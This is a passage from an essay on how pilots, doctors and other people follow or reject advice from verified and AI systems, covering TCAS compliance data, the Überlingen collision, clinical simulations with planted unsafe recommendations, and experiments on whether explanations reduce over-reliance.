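|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 21% | 14% | 30% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 31% | 23% | 34% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| All | 1,032 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 58% | 55% |

The figures for 12 and 16 seconds cover only advisories that were still in force at those times. The total includes three advisories to maintain vertical speed.

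The 34% is probably far too high, because the strict scoring is based only on which way the aircraft is moving after eight seconds. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS advises her to level off. If she responds as its designers expect, waiting five seconds and then slowing the climb at a quarter of gravity, she will still be climbing at about 660 feet a minute after eight seconds, which the strict scoring counts as the opposite direction.

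The lenient scoring allows for reaction time and the limit on acceleration. By that measure, 55% of pilots followed the advice, 31% responded weakly, 9% did not respond, 4% responded too strongly and 1% moved in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict scoring over-counts opposite responses, but want data recorded on board aircraft to check.

The lenient scoring is also closer to the ACAS X theorem's assumptions, because the theorem covers pilots who do more than the advice requires. About 59% of these pilots would therefore have met its assumption about the initial response, and the guarantee would not have covered the other 41%.

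Slowness explains only some of this. Of the 91 pilots whose advice to climb was still in force after 12 seconds, 71 were in the same category as at eight seconds, so most of those who responded weakly at first did not improve. Pilots also failed to follow more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed TCAS's first one, although there were only about 30 of these. Fortune (2015) reported a similar pattern in an earlier Eurocontrol study, where about 25% of responses to warnings were wrong, rising to 36% for follow-up warnings. This is a problem for "safeable" advice, which is safe only because a stronger advisory can come later.

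### How much safety was lost

The study could not establish how much these responses reduced safety. In close encounters where TCAS advised a descent, the aircraft passed 407 feet apart vertically on average when the pilot followed the advice, 295 feet when the pilot responded too weakly, and 60 feet when the pilot responded in the opposite direction. But those averages come from four, twelve and two cases, respectively. A proper estimate would also require knowing how far apart the aircraft would have been without TCAS.

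Pilots who do not follow a TCAS advisory are often safe anyway. Most advisories in IATA and Eurocontrol's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) told pilots to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet from another aircraft's, and the pilot usually intends to level off anyway. But the study also estimates that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and calls the pilot's response the most important single influence on its performance.

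American data are older but more plentiful. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) analysed 80,955 encounters that began with advice to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, well below the advised 1,500 feet a minute. Even so, only 56% complied. When the advice would have reversed the aircraft's vertical motion, 29% did.

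ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS II, uses the same displays and range of advisories as TCAS II. IATA (the airlines' trade association) and Eurocontrol recommend scoring pilots' responses to both systems the same way. IATA also planned to add measures based on the lenient scoring to its data service for airlines in 2025. A proof about the software gives pilots no new reason to respond faster, though fewer needless alerts might.

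### The reasons pilots give

Eurocontrol's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) includes a survey of 3,800 pilots, about 1,400 of whom had received an advisory in the previous five years. Their answers suggest that pilots fail to follow about 11% of advisories, far fewer than in the radar studies. Some pilots may not have realised how weakly they had responded to an advisory.

Pilots in the survey gave 131 reasons for not following an advisory. The most common, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft and chose to avoid it by eye. Advisories that ended before the pilot could respond accounted for another 15%, and being close to the ground accounted for 11%. Five pilots had contradictory instructions from a controller, and six did not trust the system.

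According to the study, about 38% of these refusals may have been legitimate. That figure appears to include the six pilots who distrusted TCAS, who are reclassified in the study as having judged the advisory false. It does not include pilots who relied on what they saw. IATA and Eurocontrol explain that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the warning, or may not be the only one.

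The rules on following advisories vary. Londner and Moss note that American crews may decline an advisory when they have definitely seen the intruder and can keep clear of it. They also cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories concerned aircraft that were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. When two aircraft were approaching parallel runways and the advisory would have reversed the pilot's vertical motion, only 7% complied. These pilots can often see the other aircraft, and climbing would mean abandoning the landing. Many were probably right that there was no danger, which makes it harder to persuade them to obey the next warning.

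### Überlingen and conflicting instructions

In July 2002, a DHL cargo plane and a Russian charter flight were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. The collision killed 71 people, according to Fortune.

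TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their advisories, so that one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who does the opposite therefore moves towards an aircraft whose crew is doing as advised. Controllers can't prevent this, because they don't know about an advisory until a pilot reports it. Under international rules, an advisory now outranks a controller's instruction.

Pilots have made the same mistake since. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes a 2011 encounter over Switzerland in which an experienced crew followed a controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was advising them to climb. They passed an airliner at a distance of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. In a similar case in Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), a Boeing 737 crossed another aircraft's altitude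 less than a nautical mile from it. If the pilot had climbed as advised, the two aircraft would have been 600 feet apart vertically.

### Losing confidence after an error

Pilots rarely disregarded advice because they distrusted it, but distrust may matter more with other advisers. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", people's loss of confidence in an algorithm after they see it err. In their experiments, participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

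In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person, so people don't avoid algorithms in general. The participants had mostly not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain why they gave its advice more weight.

Even a guaranteed adviser will make visible mistakes that its guarantee doesn't cover. A doctor who notices that the dosing tool didn't account for a patient's kidney function may start to ignore its limit on fluids too, although that limit is as reliable as before. A needless collision warning can have the same effect, even if obeying it would have been safe.

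Dietvorst and his colleagues reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. But if users could freely adjust the advice of a guaranteed system, they could end up with an action that hasn't been proved safe. A dosing system, for example, could instead show every dose that passes the safety check and let the doctor choose among them.

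### When rejecting verified advice is reasonable

If an assumption behind a guarantee fails, the guarantee is no longer a reason to follow the advice. The ACAS X theorem, for example, doesn't account for the ground. IATA and Eurocontrol sensibly tell pilots that warnings about stalling, wind shear or hitting the ground take priority over a collision advisory.

A pilot who sees another aircraft has weaker grounds for ignoring the advice, because she believes she can manage without it but has no evidence that an assumption has failed. Seeing the intruder turn would show that the straight-line assumption has failed, but she would still need a better plan than the system's next advisory, and TCAS reassesses the situation every second.

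A doctor who suspects that an assumption has failed can also be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients have heart failure that is missing from their records, so the tool doesn't apply its upper limit on fluids. She suspects the problem in eight of them and in 50 patients whose records are correct. Her suspicion is therefore right in only 8 of 58 cases, or 14%. She should check the patient's heart before deciding, because always rejecting the advice when she suspects an error would deprive many patients of fluid they need, and always following it would harm some of the eight.

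Physicians also reject some safe recommendations, but they often have time to check a recommendation first. Pilots usually receive a collision advisory only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. This short window is the best argument for deciding in advance which warnings pilots may overrule, and for giving them a stricter rule than physicians.

### Training and automatic response

Advisories are rare, at roughly one for every 6,000 flight hours in the European data, so pilots get little practice outside training. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested airline pilots in a simulated busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgment. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of the time that an advisory was in force, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Only those runs meet the assumption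 of a theorem that requires continuous compliance.

Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. In *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, pilots practised in a simulator with conflicting information from TCAS and a controller, and afterwards complied more often when the two disagreed. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013) found that training also reduced overly aggressive responses. In the Eurocontrol survey, 58% of pilots who had not followed an advisory said their simulator sessions warned them that an advisory was coming, compared with 46% of pilots who had followed theirs. This is only a correlation, but unannounced advisories are easy to add to a training session.

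Another option is to have the autopilot fly the advisory. Most Airbus models can now do this, and the manoeuvre starts without delay. If the autopilot accelerates at only 0.15 of gravity, an aircraft that began in level flight would gain about 135 feet in eight seconds. With the slowest pilot the theorem allows, who reacts after five seconds and then pulls up at a quarter of gravity, it would gain 36 feet.

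In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, automatic response increased full compliance overall, but compliance fell sharply for "crossing climbs", where the aircraft has to climb through the intruder's altitude. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* points out that pilots still have to judge when to disengage the automation. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), advises crews to leave the autopilot connected and watch it closely.

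For a dosing tool, the equivalent would be a pump that gives each recommended dose unless the doctor stops it. This would prevent many accidental departures from the advice, but it would also remove the moment when a doctor might notice that the record is wrong. This design therefore makes sense only where the assumptions are easy to monitor.

### Guarantees that expect some disobedience

The maker can also assume less about how the user will respond. In the earlier example of two aircraft meeting head-on, advice to climb had to come at a distance of about 8,900 feet for a pilot who responds after five seconds. If the pilot then climbs at only 400 feet a minute, the distance rises to about 16,800 feet. Earlier warnings would protect pilots who respond weakly, though not those who do nothing, and would cause more needless alerts.

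A maker who can't assume compliance can still estimate the remaining risk, but an average compliance rate may be misleading. Suppose 80% of pilots comply in one kind of situation and 40% in another, and the two kinds are equally common, so the average is 60%. Without advice, 10 encounters of the first kind and 40 of the second would end in a near collision, and following the advice always prevents one. A calculation based on the average predicts 20 near collisions, but the real number is 26. Londner and Moss found this kind of error when they simulated nearly four million encounters. The estimated collision risk rose as they made their model of pilots' responses more specific, because pilots were less likely to comply in the more dangerous encounters.

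How often people follow each kind of advice affects which advice a system should give. In the American data, pilots followed 29% of advisories that reversed their vertical motion and, by calculation, about 71% of the others. If those rates held, a reversal that always works when followed would protect 29% of pilots. Advice to continue in the same direction would protect 64%, even if it worked only 90% of the time when followed. A system that ranked advice only by what can be proved about pilots who follow it would select the reversal.

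## How often people follow unsafe advice

In a hospital, a proof that an advisory tool never recommends a dangerous dose would add very little if doctors checked every recommended dose and reliably rejected dangerous ones. Several experiments have tested how reliable this kind of human check is by giving people bad advice and counting how often they followed it.

### Intensive care doctors and extreme doses

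*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes the most direct test. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

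The researchers invented all the recommendations, 152 safe and 76 unsafe, instead of using a real AI. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to build some trust.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, but about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would still have reached a patient.

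According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations. That figure also counts cases where the physician let the recommendation through but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The researchers assume the colleague would most likely have rejected it, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. A request for help is also weak evidence that the physician noticed the danger, because physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 36% after safe advice, compared with 57% after unsafe advice. On a night shift with no senior colleague available, 83% is the better estimate of how many would reject unsafe advice.

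Physicians who stopped a recommendation, even an unsafe one, could still move their own prescription towards it. On average, their vasopressor doses moved by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what the physicians had planned, which left more room to move, and the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

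The 83% is probably higher than it would be on a real ward. The researchers counted only extreme doses as unsafe, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with raised blood pressure and leaky heart valves, which they acknowledge may have inflated the figure. Physicians with identical information chose very different doses, so an extreme dose is easier to recognize as unsafe than a moderately high one that a colleague might have chosen. The physicians had also just settled on their own doses, which made it easy to see how far the AI's differed. They were under no time pressure, and they knew that the AI had been validated only on past records.

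Extreme doses are also the easiest errors to write into a specification. A shield built on the researchers' definition of unsafe would have blocked all 76 unsafe recommendations and none of the safe ones, provided the patients' records were correct. A guarantee would therefore outperform doctors even on the errors they catch best. Doctors' checks are more valuable for errors that the specification leaves out, but this experiment didn't include any.

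Each physician received two unsafe recommendations, and for one of them the nurse also tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them.

### Wrong diagnoses in primary care

A doctor who agrees with bad advice may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate such mistakes from those caused by the advice. In Madrid, 13 family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctors never saw.

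| | Doctors saw the suggestion | Doctors did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| First diagnosis matched a correct suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The 57% overstates the effect of the wrong suggestions, because doctors matched 40% of them without seeing them. Hard cases mislead doctors and software in similar ways. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 3-point fall to a 37-point rise.

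The second row of the table suggests that the doctors were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement with it by about 18 points when it was correct and 16 points when it was wrong. The doctors still benefited overall because the assistant was right more often than not. They could list up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic may be smaller. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

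A wrong first diagnosis is also less serious than a wrong dose, since the doctor can still order tests. But some wrong diagnoses still affect treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that computers misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

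Doctors trained in using AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

Doctors can also harm patients by ignoring an adviser that is right. The latest version of the NOHARM paper adds a randomised trial of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Wu and colleagues had each physician write plans for six cases from the benchmark: two without AI, two with access to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher if they included appropriate actions and left out harmful ones, and severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones.

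Physicians scored significantly higher with access to AI, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Physicians with AI still did worse than the leading models alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant any messages, and they averaged 1.8 messages a case.

The physicians often left appropriate AI recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything the assistant recommended, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. Wu and colleagues don't report how often physicians copied a harmful recommendation, so we can't tell from the trial how well they caught the AI's errors. But the score penalises harmful additions, so the assistant's good recommendations must have raised scores more than its bad ones lowered them. Under-reliance was therefore the bigger problem with this assistant on these cases.

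An earlier trial with GPT-4 also found no sign that access to AI made doctors' answers more harmful. According to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025), 3.7% of answers from physicians with the chatbot could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% from physicians without it. The potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups.

These trials measure the net effect of everything the AI recommended, so a benefit from good advice can hide harm from bad advice. A hospital that wants to know whether doctors catch dangerous advice has to insert some deliberately and count how often they catch it.

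### People who cannot check the advice

The people who followed bad advice most often had almost no way to check it. In a University of California, Merced study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

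When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory (135 participants) and 67.3% online (423 participants). They reversed the decision to fire or hold back in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online. These percentages are shares of disagreements, not of participants. The accuracy of their identifications fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online when the robot disagreed.

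The instructions warned participants that mistakes could kill children. But participants had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's opinion, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and switching is sensible for someone who believes the robot is more able. People who kept their answer had been more confident in it, at about 66% on average, than those who switched, at about 50%.

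The result may not extend to advice that people feel able to judge for themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But their written accounts may not reflect what influenced their decisions.

Patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice are in a similar position to the drone operators. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models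 named one in fewer than 35% of cases, which was worse than the other group. The two groups were about equally good at deciding where to seek care.

Many participants left out symptoms that the models needed, and they picked from the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant.

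Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably notice that the second answer was dangerous, but a patient who needed to ask probably wouldn't. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time, compared with 58% to 76% for language models. Newer models will give better answers, but that won't help patients recognise the bad ones. When a system advises patients directly, the fact that a person checks every recommendation is therefore almost no reason to consider it safe.

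### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be ranked exactly. But how often people followed unsafe advice seemed to vary with how much information they had to check it against.

| Who received the advice | What happened when it was wrong | What they could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care physicians | Let 17% through | Their own dose, the chart and the patient |
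| Family doctors | Matched 57%, against 40% without seeing it | An interview, but no tests or references |
| Online drone operators | Changed their answer in 67% of disagreements, whether the robot was right or wrong | A brief memory |

Expertise helps, but how much depends on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% correctly and inexperienced ones 19.8%. In the intensive care simulation, junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe doses at similar rates,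 perhaps because the doses were so extreme that even juniors could spot them.

In the Madrid experiment, the weakest doctors seemed to gain most from the assistant, about 35 percentage points in the lowest quarter, while the best gained nothing. Part of this difference may come from how Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the doctors. They used results without the assistant, so a doctor who happened to do badly in those consultations would appear to improve with it.

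The size of an error has the clearest effect on whether people notice it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then reviewed an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately changed. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They revised their own ratings about as often after planted errors (21%) as after correct ratings (17%). As in intensive care, people can notice that advice is wrong and still be influenced by it.

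There is less evidence on time pressure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. But none of the experiments in the table varied the time available. Cusacovich and colleagues checked whether the assistant's benefit changed with the number of consultations in the previous two hours and found no significant effect, though with 13 doctors they could easily have missed one. The intensive care physicians had about seven minutes for each patient and nobody else to look after, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen on a busy night.

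### When errors are rare

All of these advisers were often wrong. A third of the intensive care recommendations were unsafe, and the family doctors' assistant was wrong in more than a third of consultations. A product good enough to sell should fail much less often, which could make each failure harder to catch.

People check recommendations less when unsafe ones are rare, partly because each check is less likely to find an error. Suppose it takes a minute to check a recommendation properly. If 1 in 20 is unsafe, a doctor finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, she finds one for every 167 hours, which is more than four working weeks. A busy doctor has better uses for that time, so checking less is a reasonable decision.

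Most of her objections would also be mistaken. If 1% of recommendations were unsafe and she stopped them at the rates seen in the intensive care simulation, she would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. After a few weeks of finding that the tool had been right, she would probably stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe.

Even people who want to stay alert may be unable to. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research showing that people can't sustain effective attention for hours while waiting for a rare event. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours also tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

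*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, by contrast, reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect perfection and overreact to its mistakes. People with highly reliable aids also make faster and more accurate decisions than people with poor ones. But frequent errors don't guarantee that people will be vigilant. The drone operators kept deferring to a robot that was no better than chance because they never found out the right answers. Doctors are often slow to find out too, since a patient may get worse for many reasons besides a bad dose.

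Deferring to a good adviser can also be the right policy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who decides case by case whether to accept advice:

accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*ah*

Here *p* is how often the person is right without the AI, *a* is how often the AI is right, *h* is the share of correct advice the person follows, and *f* is the share of incorrect advice they follow. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%. If she follows all its advice, she is right 95% of the time. If she follows only 20% of its incorrect advice but also only half of its correct advice, she is right about 84% of the time.

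A better adviser can therefore reduce total harm even if it makes people less careful. In the earlier example of a guarantee that backfires, the original system gave dangerous advice in 10 of every 100 cases, and users missed two of them. If a better system gave dangerous advice in only one of every 100 cases, users would miss at most one, even if they caught nothing. Complacency could cancel out a smaller improvement, as it can with a guarantee.

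These calculations treat all errors as equally serious. A doctor who sensibly defers to a good adviser will let through nearly all of its remaining mistakes, including any fatal ones. As the adviser improves, the argument that the doctor's review makes a guarantee unnecessary gets weaker, and ruling out the worst errors in advance becomes more useful.

Nobody has measured how well doctors catch the errors of an adviser that is almost always right, because a study would need so many cases. The intensive care study needed 228 simulated consultations to present 76 unsafe recommendations. With an adviser that failed once in 1,000 cases, it would have needed about 76,000. A hospital could measure its doctors' catch rate by occasionally planting a bad recommendation in the working system and revealing it before anyone acts on it. This would also give the doctors practice, much as unannounced advisories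 do for pilots in a simulator. If the system carries a guarantee, the planted errors should be of kinds that the guarantee doesn't cover, since doctors still have to catch those.

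## Whether explanations help people reject unsafe advice

Many designers hope that people will catch more bad advice if the system explains its recommendations. Suppose a dosing tool recommends a much higher dose of vasopressor and lists a very low blood pressure reading as its main reason. A doctor who knows that the sensor has slipped can reject the dose. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a similar example, in which software diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung.

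An explanation can help a person reject unsafe advice only if the person looks at it, understands it and finds the fault. Fok and Weld point out that the explanation may have no fault to find, because a system can make a bad decision for a believable reason. A system can also be right for a bad reason, and then the explanation may lead the person to reject good advice.

### Where doctors looked

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, studied the first step, attention. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating simulated patients with sepsis, in sessions like those in the experiment where doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses. A screen showed each recommendation with four explanations: examples from the training data, a comparison of the system's scores for different doses, a mortality estimate, and the measurements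 that had most influenced the recommendation.

Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. The researchers reported that almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

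This is only weak evidence that explanations don't help. An increase from 75 to 94 is about 25%, which isn't tiny compared with the 37% for the whole screen. The researchers calculated that they had too few physicians to reliably detect an increase of that size. Every physician also saw all four explanations, so we can't tell from the study how many unsafe doses they would have accepted without any explanation.

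Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four kinds of explanation didn't match how often they looked at each. They also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's display as when looking at the patient, the monitor and the chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have given the display less thought.

In a 2023 prescribing experiment, Nagendran and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations, showing each of 86 doctors 16 written cases. Seeing the AI's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice. The shift was 85 millilitres an hour when the AI's doses came with an explanation. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram a minute with or without an explanation.

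The explanation was a list of the measurements that mattered most to the system, and several doctors commented that the list didn't make physiological sense. If a system is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors miss, its real reasons may look wrong to them even when its advice is right. The experiment measured influence on doctors' decisions and didn't test whether they could catch dangerous advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a psychiatric drug tool that did include deliberately poor recommendations, and explanations didn't help people reject them.

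### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw its reasons, shown as highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

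On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the arguments for wrong options in the same tone as those for right ones, so wrong advice also came with a plausible argument.

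Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the argument for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but they were no more accurate overall. They still had to catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result with mazes. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted, and this path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

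In 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path instead of a written list of turns. It also fell when correct answers earned more money.

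### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute both sets of results to how much effort an explanation saves. As a made-up example, suppose a small maze takes 10 seconds to solve and its highlighted path takes 8 seconds to check. The explanation saves only 2 seconds. If a large maze takes two minutes to solve and 20 seconds to check, someone who would never have solved it may still trace the path and notice that it crosses a wall.

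In Bansal's tasks, checking the AI's answer was about as much work as doing the task. A few highlighted words don't settle whether a review is positive, so a careful person still has to read all of it. A less careful person sees an explanation and accepts the answer. This account doesn't fully fit the results, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit on the medium mazes and didn't find one.

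*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) expresses the basic choice in a formula. A person can accept the AI's answer or work the problem out, which takes effort. Rearranged, the formula means that accepting is the better choice for this person whenever

*p* − *a* ≤ *c*/(*g* + *l*)

Here *p* is how often the person would be right alone, *a* is how often the AI is right, *c* is the burden of the effort, *g* is the gain from a right answer and *l* is the loss from a wrong one. If *c* is 1 and *g* + *l* is 20, the limit is 5 percentage points. A doctor who would be right 94% of the time would then accept the advice of a system that is right 90% of the time. She isn't being careless by her own reckoning, but she is saving her own effort when the patient would bear most of the loss from a wrong answer.

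Fok and Weld make a narrower claim, that explanations improve decisions only if they let a person verify the answer. They list 29 tasks from published experiments. In 24 of these, including one on sepsis treatment, the explanation didn't allow verification, and it never clearly helped the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other five, the explanation did allow verification, and the team outperformed both every time. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this pattern isn't a test of their theory.

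More recent experiments mostly fit the theory. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 experiment in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance was lower when there were links to sources or when the wrong explanations contained visible contradictions. The review distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative.

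*Show me the evidence* separated explanations from the evidence behind them. Its 208 participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight disputed claims and could click to open two supporting documents for each. They used wrong verdicts 36% of the time, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to this rate. But 83% of those who got no written explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one.

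In this experiment, reading less did no measurable harm. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. In earlier experiments where the evidence was behind links to other websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. The tasks differed, but the difference in rates is consistent with people checking more when checking is easy.

### Reasons for a choice and evidence of safety

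An explanation of why a system chose an action describes the system, whereas evidence that the action is safe concerns what will happen to the patient. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether the reader can use an explanation to check the answer matters more than whether it is true to the system's reasoning. A large model's numerical weights are a perfectly faithful account of its reasoning, but they are useless to a doctor. An argument constructed after the decision may be enough if she can follow it.

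The invented dosing tool could explain a dose of 200 millilitres with a reason, such as low blood pressure, or with evidence, such as the dose being under the heart failure ceiling of 250. A doctor can check that evidence at a glance, but it covers only one hazard and doesn't show that 200 millilitres is a better dose than 120.

Fok and Weld describe the same gap with a maze that has three exits. A highlighted path proves that one exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. They expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, but they didn't test this. Checking an explanation can also show that the AI's reason is wrong without showing that its advice is wrong. If the highlighted path goes through a wall, there may still be another way to the same exit. Similarly, a doctor who finds a silly reason behind a dose hasn't learned that the dose is dangerous, and she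 still has to work out the right one.

### Explanations and pauses fitted to trust

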